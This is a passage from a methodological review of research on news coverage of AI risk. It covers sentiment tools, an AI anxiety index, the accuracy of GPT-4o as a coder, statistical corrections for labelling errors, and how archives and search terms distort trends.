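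The cluster on weapons comes closest to a frame because it contains a problem and a proposed remedy. Its most typical words include "lethal", "letter" and "ban", presumably because of the open letters against autonomous weapons. But these words don't show whether a journalist supported the ban.

None of the 14 clusters is about losing control of AI. The largest, "Robots in Culture", contains 691 of the 3,098 articles, and its typical words include "robot", "fiction", "story" and "novel". Articles about superintelligence may well have ended up there, among the book and film reviews. Others would have ended up in the clusters on research or government policy, depending on the rest of their vocabulary. Shen's topic model of Wall Street Journal articles also had no topic for loss of control. A subject that appears in perhaps 3% of AI articles, usually in passing, rarely has enough distinctive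 words to form a cluster.

### Was coverage growing more negative before ChatGPT?

In the 2010s, many technologists believed the press was hostile to AI. The Reuters Institute recalls that Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and that others complained in private about an obsession with killer robots.

In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) examined the belief that negative news coverage, especially its use of pictures from *The Terminator*, was to blame for public worry about AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome", mainly because they thought it could terminate public engagement with AI at the outset. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through a commercial sentiment tool from Google and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.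 Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo became more critical between January 2010 and May 2021.

The two results are compatible because one concerns the level of sentiment and the other how it changed over time. If 70% of articles were positive in 2010 and 60% in 2020, coverage would show no negative bias in either year but a clear negative trend. Fast and Horvitz had already found that optimistic articles in The New York Times outnumbered pessimistic ones while worries about losing control of AI grew.

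The samples also differ. Garvey and Maskal's runs from the first years of AI research to 2018, so a downturn in 2019 or 2020 would appear only in Nguyen and Hekman's. Nguyen and Hekman cover four outlets, and they note that The New York Times and The Guardian lean left and might be harder on technology companies than centre-right newspapers are. Their average scores were indeed lower, at −0.15 and −0.02, against 0.08 for Wired and 0.32 for Gizmodo. These differences are small compared with the variation within each outlet, where scores typically varied by about 1.

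The tools could produce different results even from the same articles. Ryazanov and colleagues object that Garvey and Maskal's tool is a black box, which makes its scores hard to interpret. Nguyen and Hekman used Latent Semantic Scaling, which starts from a list of positive and negative words and scores other words by how close they are in meaning to the listed ones, based on their use in the corpus. The scores therefore suit AI news better than those from a general word list would. But the average article scores close to zero, which suggests that each score is relative to the other articles. If so, a negative score would mean that an article is more negative than most AI news, and most AI news might be positive.

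"Bias" was one of the most frequent negative words in Nguyen and Hekman's corpus, so an article about engineers who had removed bias from a medical program could score as negative. Articles about government and regulation rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and 69% of the articles in that cluster mentioned biased data. Coverage may therefore have become more negative largely because newspapers wrote more about discrimination and the laws against it, which would be a real change but one that has little to do with killer robots.

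Paluch found a slight fall in tone in later American coverage, which is consistent with Nguyen and Hekman's result. Paluch had publicly registered the opposite prediction before running the analysis, so the researcher's expectations are unlikely to explain the fall. AI news probably was mostly favourable in the 2010s and then became somewhat less so. Nguyen and Hekman's human coders checked the clusters and the risk words, but the study reports no such check of the sentiment scores, so the size of the change is unknown.

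### What the AI anxiety index measures

Sanguinetti and Palomo, in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), examined headlines for "AI anxiety", a more specific category than positive or negative tone. They define it as the unease a newspaper conveys when it presents AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of people. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The headlines date from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release.

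The index combines nine features of a headline. They include whether AI performs the action, whether it has a human verb such as "thinks", whether the headline refers to the future or to uncertainty, how many pronouns it has, how easy it is to read, and how few people, places and organisations it names. Another is whether the headline presents AI as dangerous, which a language model judged by answering four questions about AI dehumanising people, escaping their control, replacing them, or serving as a tool to discriminate, kill, disinform or steal. A "yes" to any of the four counted as danger, so a headline about biased hiring software scored the same on this feature as one about an AI uprising.

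Sanguinetti and Palomo put the nine features on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which combines features that tend to vary together into a few weighted sums called components. If headlines that make AI the actor also tend to use human verbs, both features will have large weights in the same component. They kept three components, added each headline's three scores, and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

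| | Change in the index after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| All ten newspapers | +10.6% |
| Five national newspapers | −6.8% |
| Five regional newspapers | +61.4% |

Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newspapers were less prepared for the subject and covered it more anxiously when it suddenly became popular. That is plausible, but much of the increase may come from a change in which regional papers were writing about AI. The published growth rates imply that regional papers ran about 102 of the headlines before ChatGPT's release and about 484 after it. La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten newspapers, supplied 79 of the 102 but only about 156 of the 484, so the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style. Four of the five regional papers had increases of between 16% and 59%, all smaller than the increase for the group.

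The earlier scores for some papers are also based on very few headlines. Münchner Merkur's AI headlines increased 37.6-fold, which implies that it had run only about five in the previous six months.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in catastrophic risk is that most of the nine features aren't necessarily related to danger. The index would probably rate "Could AI be planning your next holiday?" as more anxious than "Researchers in London tell British MPs of extinction risk from Google's AI". The first headline is easy to read, asks about the future, addresses the reader and has AI doing something human, while the second names several places and organisations and makes people the actors.

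The timing fits this suspicion. The index began to fall in both national and regional papers in March 2023, just as the debate about extinction took off with the pause letter and then Hinton's departure from Google. If the index measured alarm about catastrophe, it should have risen.

The nine features also don't reflect a single quality very consistently. McDonald's omega, which measures this consistency, was 0.587 even after Sanguinetti and Palomo dropped five weaker features. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The index is better understood as a measure of headline style that combines clickbait with a tendency to write about AI as if it were a person.

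The anxiety score is also built on a particular view of AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo consider it a misconception that AI is autonomous and opaque. Their example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called AI an alien intelligence that might destroy civilisation. Some AI researchers think that autonomous systems could escape human control, and a newspaper that accurately reported their view would score as more anxious.

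### Do the headlines show "AI phobia"?

In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (2025), Samuel, Khanna and colleagues analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and concluded that fearful language has a consistently notable presence in AI news. An earlier version, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), calls the level of fear "unreasonable". It reports that the headlines came from Google News, from November 2020 to February 2024, and that 67,091 remained after cleaning.

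Four sentiment tools gave different results for these headlines. VADER, which scores texts from −1 to +1, gave a slightly positive average of 0.175. AFINN, which adds up word values between −5 and +5, also gave a slightly positive average, 0.346. TextBlob, which uses the same scale as VADER, gave a nearly neutral average of −0.040. FLAIR, a classifier, labelled 39.7% of the headlines negative and 60.3% positive.

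The researchers emphasise the 39.7% figure, but FLAIR had no neutral category, so it classified even routine announcements of new chips as positive or negative. This limitation matters a great deal for headlines. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using generative AI, cites a global study in which most AI headlines were neutral. Among the rest, negative headlines outnumbered positive ones.

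The study's best evidence comes from human coders, who read 12,000 randomly chosen headlines and marked 1,284 of them (10.7%) as likely to cause fear, worry, anxiety or concern. In a random sample that large, chance could shift the figure by only about half a percentage point, but the coders' judgement could shift it much more. For example, they marked "OpenAI aiming to create AI as smart as humans, helped by funds from Microsoft" as fear-inducing, although some readers would find it exciting and others would read it as investment news. The study describes several rounds of review but gives no figure for agreement between coders.

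The corpus could also understate how fearful press coverage was. Its largest sources included PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, and the researchers found company blogs from Microsoft and Nvidia in it. Roe and Perkins classified 37% of headlines from British newspapers in the first five months of 2023 as "Impending Danger", so the share of fearful headlines in ordinary newspapers may well be higher than 10.7%.

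But the share of headlines that are fearful can't show a phobia, which is a fear out of proportion to the danger. A headline about criminals cloning a child's voice is frightening and may be justified. The researchers recognise this distinction and leave the sorting of justified warnings from exaggerated ones to future work. Until someone does that, "phobia" is their opinion of the coverage, not a measurement. They start from the view that AI is no more dangerous in itself than a mathematics textbook, and anyone who believes that will find most warnings excessive.

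They also count "AI safety", "AI regulation" and "responsible AI" among the phrases that promote fear. But companies use "responsible AI" in their own advertising, and a sentiment tool may score "safety" as reassuring.

Samuel and colleagues also defend their concern by arguing that a small amount of frightening news can have a large effect. The earlier version compares such news to a pinch of cyanide in a bowl of rice. This might be true, but it is a claim about readers, which counting headlines can't test. The study also can't show that fear was growing, because it has no separate figures for each year.

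The researchers also trained programs to recognise fearful headlines, but one program's test result overstates how precise it would be on real AI news. The program, which used logistic regression, was tested on 771 headlines, half of them fearful. It found 324 of the 385 fearful ones (84%) and wrongly flagged 70 of the other 386, so its precision was 82%. In real AI news, only about one headline in nine is fearful. With the same error rates, the program would flag about 3,024 of the 12,000 random headlines, or a quarter, but only 1,081 of those would be fearful, so its precision would drop to 36%. An existing program marketed as detecting "fear-mongering" did worse in the test, finding only 58% of the fearful headlines.

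### What human coding would settle

To test one of these tools, people have to code a random sample of the same articles without seeing the tool's results or, if possible, the publication dates. The sample must include articles the tool did not flag, to show what it missed. Coders should record an article's tone separately from whether it mentions extinction or loss of control, because the two often diverge.

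Researchers also need to repeat the check for each period they compare. After ChatGPT, words like "risk" and "safety" spread into routine business stories, which would lower a danger dictionary's precision. After the extinction statement, journalists had a standard phrase for the subject, which would raise the dictionary's recall. Researchers can estimate the real number of relevant articles by multiplying the number flagged by precision and dividing by recall. The figures below are invented.

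| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Estimated relevant articles | 160 | 200 |

The program's count quadruples, while the number of articles about catastrophe rises by a quarter. A researcher who had checked the dictionary only on articles from 2022 would not notice the error.

To test the anxiety index, researchers could ask people to rate how unsettling each headline makes AI seem, then compare their ratings with its scores. To resolve the dispute over tone before ChatGPT, coders would need to rate a few hundred articles from each year of the 2010s, drawn from a wider range of newspapers, and both sentiment tools would need to score the same articles. If the coders found a decline that Google's tool missed, the tool would be inaccurate. If neither found a decline, Nguyen and Hekman's trend would probably be due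 to their four outlets or to words like "bias".

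## Can language models code news about AI risk accurately?

A language model processes whole sentences, so it can often distinguish an article that warns of extinction from one that mocks the warning, which a word list can't do. In the most relevant published test, OpenAI's GPT-4o found nearly all the statements about existential risk, but a quarter of the statements it flagged were about something else. That is a good result for such a rare subject, but errors of this size can seriously distort a count. Researchers can correct them only if people have coded part of the same material.

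### From article to category

Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o for three successive steps in both the 27-country study and the six-country study. The first step filtered out articles that described no impact of AI, good or bad. To test this filter, one of the researchers read 300 randomly chosen articles and found that 77% described an impact. GPT-4o's macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was 0.82. The sample size and both results are the same in the six-country study, so the two studies may share a single test.

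The filter could be worse at recognising extinction stories than this score suggests. The prompt defined an impact as an effect, consequence or outcome of an AI system. An article in which a scientist warns that a future AI might kill everyone may describe no effect of an existing system, so a filter that applied the definition strictly could reject it. The researchers tested the filter on AI news in general, so nobody knows how many such articles it dropped.

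GPT-4o then summarised each harm in one sentence. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues checked the summaries for 50 articles against the original text and found them sound for 48. GPT-4o missed the harms in one of the remaining two articles and listed a harm with no direct link to an AI system in the other.

Finally, GPT-4o assigned each summary to exactly one category. It was given only the summary, so it couldn't recover anything lost earlier. If the filter keeps 85% of the articles that warn of extinction, the summaries mention the warning in 95% of those, and the last step correctly categorises 95% of those summaries, the whole process would find 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%, of the articles, although each step looks fairly accurate.

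The prompt for this last step, as printed in the 27-country study, mistakenly defines "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI and problems of fairness, which is the definition of the ethics category. The study's list of definitions correctly defines them in terms of extinction and the collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o identified existential risks so well in the test that either the mistake is only in the printed version or the model relied on the category's name rather than the definition.

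### Why 0.60 and 0.90 are hard to compare

GPT-4o's macro F1 for assigning categories was 0.60 in the 27-country study and 0.90 in the six-country study, but the two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Categories scored | 13 | 7 |
| Summaries coded by hand | 1,060 | 300 |
| A category for "no impact" | Yes | No |
| Lowest and highest F1 | 0.10 and 1.00 | 0.76 and 1.00 |
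| Macro F1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Broad categories are easier to get right. In the six-country study, "AI system safety, failures and limitations" includes both extinction and unreliable software, so confusing the two would not lower a model's score. GPT-4o's perfect F1 of 1.00 for that category therefore doesn't measure how well it recognised extinction. The test was also small, with 300 summaries across seven categories, an average of about 43 each. If this category contained 30, GPT-4o could have got a perfect score by luck while missing up to about one in ten such harms in the full set.

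GPT-4o scored low in the 27-country study partly because it rarely recognised summaries that described no real harm. The human coders put 97 of the 1,060 summaries in this "no impact" category, and GPT-4o recognised only about five of them. It put most of the rest into various harm categories, which also lowered its precision in those categories. The study's total of 47,731 harms is therefore probably about 10% too high. The researchers published results for only six categories, and GPT-4o's average F1 for those six is 0.77.

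They chose the six because GPT-4o's recall was at least 0.70 for each. They also reviewed its mistakes and found that it had usually picked another plausible category, though they judged 155 of the 1,060 labels plainly wrong. High recall is not enough for a count, however, because a model that flags too much will have high recall and still exaggerate the total. For existential risk, the published precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.95 imply these numbers:

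| | People: existential | People: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: existential | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| GPT-4o: something else | 2 | 1,010 | 1,012 |
| Total | 38 | 1,022 | 1,060 |

The F1 score of 0.84 is the second highest of the 13, after the one for environmental risks. But GPT-4o flagged 48 statements when there were only 38, so its count was 26% too high. With so few examples, its true precision could be from about 0.6 to 0.85.

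### How a few false alarms inflate a rare category

Suppose 3% of 10,000 articles are really about extinction. A model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About extinction | 300 | 270 |
| About something else | 9,700 | 485 |
| Total | 10,000 | 755 |

The model flags 7.55% of articles, two and a half times the true share, and nearly two thirds of the flagged articles are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the vast majority of articles don't cover the subject. If the subject appeared in half of all articles, the same model would flag 47.5%, close to the true share.

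These errors also make trends look smaller than they are. If the true share doubled from 3% to 6%, the reported share would rise by only a third, from 7.55% to 10.1%.

If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. The reported share consists of the real cases the model catches plus its false alarms:

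reported share = 0.90 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, that is (0.0755 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0255 ÷ 0.85, or exactly 3%.

In practice researchers have to estimate the error rates, and for a rare subject the false-alarm rate matters most. If they check 300 articles about other subjects and find 5% wrongly flagged, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6%. To know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, they would have to read about 1,800 such articles. A mistake about the catch rate affects the result less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected share would be 3.4%.

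The correction also fails if a model can barely tell the two kinds of article apart, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, researchers would divide by the difference, 0.1, which magnifies small errors tenfold.

### Correcting the figure for existential risk

Allaham and colleagues did not correct their counts for GPT-4o's errors, but they published the figures needed to do so. GPT-4o labelled 1,647 of the 47,731 statements existential, or 3.45%. In the test, it correctly identified 36 of 38 existential statements and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 1,022, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the existential share to 2.4%.

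Another method, prediction-powered inference, gives nearly the same answer. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, it adjusts the model's result for the whole corpus by the gap between human and model codes in the hand-coded sample. In that sample, GPT-4o labelled 4.53% of the statements existential and human coders labelled 3.58%, so the model was about 0.94 points too high. Subtracting that from the model's 3.45% for the whole corpus leaves 2.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The margin would be about 1.1 points with the hand-coded sample alone, so the model's labels add information even though many are wrong.

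By this estimate, the 27-country corpus contains about 1,200 statements about existential risk rather than 1,647. The share of harm articles that mention existential risk would fall from 7.2% by a smaller proportion, because an article with one wrong label may also have a correct one. That share is probably still above 5%, before accounting for any articles that the filter wrongly dropped.

Both corrections assume that the hand-coded statements are a simple random sample, but they may not be. The researchers had earlier used software to group the statements and kept the 212 largest groups, which contained 80% of the statements. The sample of 1,060 is five times 212. If they took five statements from each group, smaller groups are overrepresented and a fifth of the statements could not have been selected. That could explain why GPT-4o flagged 4.5% of the sample but only 3.5% of the whole set,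 though the difference might be due to chance.

Uneven sampling isn't a problem in itself. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, deliberately put extra articles that blamed someone into its test sample. It found that the language model missed about 17% of the blame, so it treated the model's counts as minimums. A team that knows each article's chance of selection can weight the articles correctly with a method called design-based supervised learning. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both this method and prediction-powered inference.

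Small samples are a bigger obstacle. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference in simulations with 50 hand-checked items. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but their intervals were 19 to 43 percentage points wide. Even if correct, an estimate that extinction appears in between 0% and 20% of articles would be too imprecise to be useful.

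Error rates may also differ between sets of texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to comparisons between two human reviewers, although its test set contained no such comparisons. The researchers call their assumption that the error rates carry over to these comparisons plausible but untested. A study of AI news would make the same kind of assumption if it measured GPT-4o's error rates on American articles from 2022 and used them to correct results for Indian articles from 2024.

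### The moral of the story

Piper and Pearman asked language models for an article's moral, the lesson a reader is supposed to take from it, which is a harder task than identifying the harms it mentions. They collected 48,201 articles that mention AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. GPT-4o named each article's three central topics, and they kept the 8,924 articles for which AI was one. On 100 hand-labelled articles, this filter had an F1 of 0.85. They also kept 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison. Their abstract describes all 12,924 as articles about AI, although the filter had rejected these 4,000.

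GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article and reduced it to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman used eight versions of the prompt and chose one at random for each article, so that the results would not depend on a single wording. They counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "ethics" or "privacy".

North American articles about AI had cautionary morals 15.1 percentage points more often than articles from the other regions. Their keywords included "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation" unusually often, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5 points. They conclude that most of the gap reflects generally negative reporting in North America rather than a special worry about AI.

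The difference between regions is convincing because it remained when any one newspaper was left out and when either model was used alone. The study's explanation for it is weaker. An article that warns about AI will usually sound negative because it contains a warning, so adjusting for negativity removes part of what the study was meant to measure. The same two models produced both the morals and the sentiment ratings. The sentiment prompt, as printed, is about how the story represents AI, which makes little sense for comparison articles that are mainly about something else. If the models were given that prompt for all 12,924 articles, the ratings don't measure how negative North American news is in general.

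The check on the morals was also fairly easy to pass. People rated the keywords for 100 of the AI articles and found at least moderately relevant ones for 96% of them with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini. But a reader may accept "caution" as a relevant keyword and still have drawn a different lesson from the article. Wu and Piper set a stricter test in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) by comparing morals written by models with morals written by people in several languages. They had to inspect the human answers that most resembled a machine's, in case the participants had used a chatbot.

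In Piper and Pearman's statistics, the result depends heavily on the choice of model. With the same prompt, Gemini would give about 65% of the North American AI articles a cautionary moral and GPT-4o only about 48%. Gemini's figure for the Chinese newspapers is 46%, so switching models changes the result about as much as switching from North American articles to Chinese ones. Rewording the prompt matters less, with Gemini's North American figure staying between 64% and 70%. Both models coded every article, so the difference between them doesn't undermine the comparison between regions. But a team that coded articles from 2023 with Gemini and articles from 2024 with GPT-4o could report a steep fall in cautionary articles even if there was none.

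Their measure is also much broader than catastrophic risk. "Trust" and "security" are among the 13 cautionary words, so an article about protecting customers' data would count.

### How labelling errors become false findings

Coding errors are most misleading when their rates differ between the groups that researchers compare. Suppose 3% of articles in both left-wing and right-wing outlets are about extinction, and a model correctly flags 90% of them in each group. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other left-wing articles and 7% of the other right-wing ones, perhaps because right-wing outlets publish more complaints about "doomers", the estimated shares will be about 7.5% and 9.5%. A larger corpus would not correct this false gap, and with enough articles the gap would be statistically significant.

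In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, such as recognising the political leaning of news articles. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human codes and the models' codes to see how often the conclusions differed. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

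Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the model used in both of Allaham and colleagues' studies, did slightly better than any other model they tested. When the human codes showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's codes showed one 26% of the time. When the human codes did show a difference, GPT-4o's showed none 32% of the time and the opposite difference 4% of the time. Together, these figures give an overall risk of about 31% of reaching a wrong conclusion, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. The risk was 5% for recognising humour but over 65% for some models on tasks such as identifying frames, which is closer to what researchers do with AI news.

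In some tasks, models with F1 scores above 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions more than half the time. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The small gap in coverage of existential risk between right-biased and left-biased outlets is close to that threshold.

Baumann and colleagues also show that a dishonest researcher could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human codes showed none, just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. They therefore recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance, or at least publish the results of every combination they tried.

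The 31% figure isn't a direct estimate of how often studies of AI news are wrong. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained some keyword with texts that didn't, and most published comparisons have a better rationale. Many results in AI news are also much larger than the borderline ones where models did worst. Models newer than GPT-4o may well make fewer mistakes, though the gains from using larger models were already shrinking among those tested.

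Hand coding protects against false findings. With only 100 human codes and no model, false positives fell to around 10%. The statistical corrections also brought false positives down to normal levels, but they raised the share of real differences that researchers would miss by up to 60 percentage points. This tradeoff between false positives and missed differences is particularly difficult for extinction, because so few articles mention it.

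Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, reached a similar conclusion from news alone. They compared language models with trained people on 3,314 American articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The people consistently did better than the language models, and smaller, older kinds of language software also did better on some tasks. The researchers could not tell which program suited a task without checking the program's results against human coding.

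### Do models judge texts about AI differently?

GPT-4o and Gemini come from companies that much of this coverage criticises, so they may not treat AI as they would any other subject. There is evidence that language models favour AI in other tasks. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models and found that all overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the predicted salary rose by about 10%. They also cite a survey-based study in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence.

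None of this shows that the models miscode news. Estimating a salary is very different from deciding whether a sentence mentions extinction, and a model that overrates AI careers could still identify warnings correctly. A model trained to discuss AI's dangers carefully might also have the opposite bias and code a journalist's joke as a warning.

Nobody seems to have tested whether language models rate news about AI too favorably. Piper and Pearman's articles would have suited such a test because some were about AI and others were not, but their human raters checked only the ones about AI. In North America, the models rated 33% of the AI articles negative, compared with 41% of the others. Newspapers may have covered AI less negatively than other subjects, or the models may have rated the AI articles too favorably.

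Trabelsi and colleagues' technique with job titles would work for news too. Researchers could take sentences such as "Scientists warn that AI could cause a global catastrophe", replace "AI" with "gene editing" or "nuclear power", and see whether a model's rating of the danger changes. Human coders would have to rate both versions as well, because a change wouldn't prove bias if people also rated the sentences differently. The researchers could then have people code several hundred real articles about AI and as many about other risky technologies, and compare how often the model raises false alarms and how often it catches real cases in each set. Testing models from several companies would show whether any bias is limited to one developer's models or common to all of them.

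## How do archives, search terms and missing articles distort the trend?

Most news search results never reach the coding stage. Researchers discard duplicates and irrelevant pages, but they also lose articles that are no longer online or are behind a paywall. News archives add and drop outlets, and journalists change their vocabulary. Any of these can create a false trend or hide a real one. They usually distort raw article counts more than shares.

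### From search results to corpus

Readers can trace three large collections of AI news from the first search to the final corpus. Ryazanov and colleagues used one, from 18 popular sites, to compare coverage before and after ChatGPT. Allaham and colleagues used the other two, a six-country and a 27-country collection, to study AI's harms.

| | 18 sites | Six countries | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
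| Search results | 15,539 | 921,057 | 1,218,058 |
| Results from suitable outlets | 15,539 | 178,172 | 163,314 |
| Articles with text | 15,539 | 31,252 | 42,853 |
| Final corpus | 6,055 | 12,385 | 16,312 |
| Final corpus as a share of search results | 39% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Ryazanov and colleagues ran 54 Google searches, so the same article could turn up more than once, and 31% of the results were duplicates. Another 29% were pages that mentioned AI only outside the article itself. Removing these probably made the trend more accurate. If a news site had started linking to its AI section from every page in early 2023, thousands of unrelated articles could have matched the searches from then on.

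Allaham and colleagues lost articles for other reasons. They searched GDELT, a free database of online news worldwide that gives articles' addresses but not their text, and kept only websites on Media Cloud's list of 1,064 English-language news sources. In the 27-country study, this reduced the number of outlets from 21,383 to 600 and removed corporate and technical blogs. Matching the rest to political ratings and excluding satire, conspiracy, "questionable" and "pro-science" sites left 277. These choices suit a study of national news and politics, but talk of extinction may have been most common on specialist blogs and conspiracy sites.

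The last big loss came from articles the researchers could not retrieve. Their software obtained the text of only 17.5% of the remaining articles in the six-country study and 26.2% in the 27-country study. The others were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or no longer existed. In the 27-country study, 109 of the 277 outlets supplied no articles.

### How missing pages can bend a trend

Missing articles distort a trend when the proportion missing changes over time. Allaham and colleagues studied news from January 2022 to October 2024 and consulted their lists of outlets in January 2025. If they downloaded the articles around then, the oldest were three years old and the newest a few months old. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) reviews ways to collect old news and points out that pages disappear even from websites that otherwise work. The invented figures below show how the trend could be distorted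 if older articles were harder to retrieve.

| | Early 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Proportion retrieved | 15% | 30% |
| Articles in the corpus | 150 | 600 |

Suppose coverage doubles and the share of articles retrieved also doubles. The corpus would then show coverage quadrupling. The overall retrieval rate in this example is 25%, close to the 27-country study's actual rate. Both studies report a single rate for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether it changed over time.

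If pages vanish regardless of their subject, a subject that appears in 3% of all AI articles will still appear in about 3% of those that survive. Paywalls distort the share more because they remove whole outlets. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 AI articles a year, and one mentions extinction in 6% of them and the other in 2%, for a combined share of 4%. If the first newspaper introduces a paywall and drops out of the corpus, the share falls to 2%, though neither newspaper has changed its coverage.

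A page that still exists may also have changed, because publishers rewrite headlines and update stories. A program may also save a sign-up notice instead of the article. Klimin rejected 2,374 archived pages because the software had extracted only standard website text. *Beyond time delays* (Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, 2024) examines the related problem of how web scraping distorts measures of the news people read online. The safest solution is to save articles on the day they appear, which is no longer possible for articles from 2014.

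### Search terms that match too much or too little

Short search terms are especially likely to match the wrong articles. If a search ignores capitalization, "AI" matches the name of the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei and a common Italian word meaning "to the". "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income in American tax news, and "singularity" matches articles about black holes. Researchers can require a second term, such as "computer", but they then miss relevant articles that don't contain it.

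Changes in vocabulary are harder to spot. A search for "alignment" or "existential" partly measures how fashionable the word is. Nerlich wrote in June 2023 that she knew "alignment" only from car tyres when she began her article, and now saw it everywhere. She also quotes a writer in The Independent who observed in 2022 that "existential" used to suggest personal angst but had come to refer to the fate of the planet.

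Suppose researchers read 1,000 articles about AI from each of two years and note which ones discuss catastrophe. These figures are invented.

| | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that discuss catastrophe | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, articles that use "existential risk" | 4 | 24 |
| Recall of the phrase | 20% | 60% |

A search for "existential risk" would show a sixfold increase, although the subject became only twice as common. A search for "singularity" or "superintelligence" could understate the growth if journalists had switched to "AGI". Researchers should therefore search all years for every phrase that was popular in any one of them. They should also publish a separate count for each phrase, so readers can see whether one new phrase accounts for the growth.

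Teams can also draw search terms from the articles themselves. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues collected New York Times articles containing "A.I." or "artificial intelligence" and picked out 31 relevant phrases that appeared often. They added nine more from 2,724 articles about 529 AI incidents. This is better than guessing, but the incident reports end in June 2023. The list includes ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion but not Gemini or Claude, so the search would find an article about a newer product only if it also used a general term such as "chatbot". The list also has "A.I.", as The New York Times writes it, but not "AI". If GDELT treats them as different terms, the search missed articles that used "AI" but none of the listed keywords.

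Even well-chosen words can go wrong when researchers combine them. The search that Nerlich ran in Nexis had no brackets, so there are two ways to interpret it:

- "existential risk" AND (AI OR "artificial intelligence")
- ("existential risk" AND AI) OR "artificial intelligence"

An article about artificial intelligence in banking matches only the second reading of the search string. Nexis evidently used the first, but another database might not. Brackets remove the ambiguity, and anyone repeating a search needs the exact wording.

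### What the archives contain

Researchers who study AI news have used very different archives, and each has its own weaknesses for measuring change.

| Archive | What it offers | Main danger for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nexis | Licensed articles from newspapers and other media | Identical searches give different totals |
| Factiva | Licensed articles, including news agencies | New material can enter an existing source |
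| ProQuest | Licensed articles with subject labels | Labelling practice may change |
| Media Cloud | A searchable index of open news sites, without downloadable text | The number of sources changes |
| GDELT | Addresses and automatic labels for online news | Outages, duplicates and many tiny sites |
| Google Search | Pages that Google currently lists | Older pages may be missing or rank lower |

Scholars rarely explain their choice of database. Syracuse University's *Liebler co-authors paper on news content analysis* summarises a study of content analyses from 2015 to 2020. Nexis Uni, an academic version of Nexis, was the most common database in those analyses, and few researchers mentioned any database's limitations. The study also compared Nexis Uni, Factiva, ProQuest, NewsBank and Google News, and found that they differed considerably in the number of stories, the regions and types of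 media they covered, and their coverage of a single event.

Subscription databases are weakest on outlets that began online. In *A Comparison of News Databases' Coverage of Digital-Native News*, Gilbert and Watkins looked for 47 such organisations in four databases. They found only 14, four of which had complete coverage by date. A study based on these databases could miss when a subject moved between newspapers and websites.

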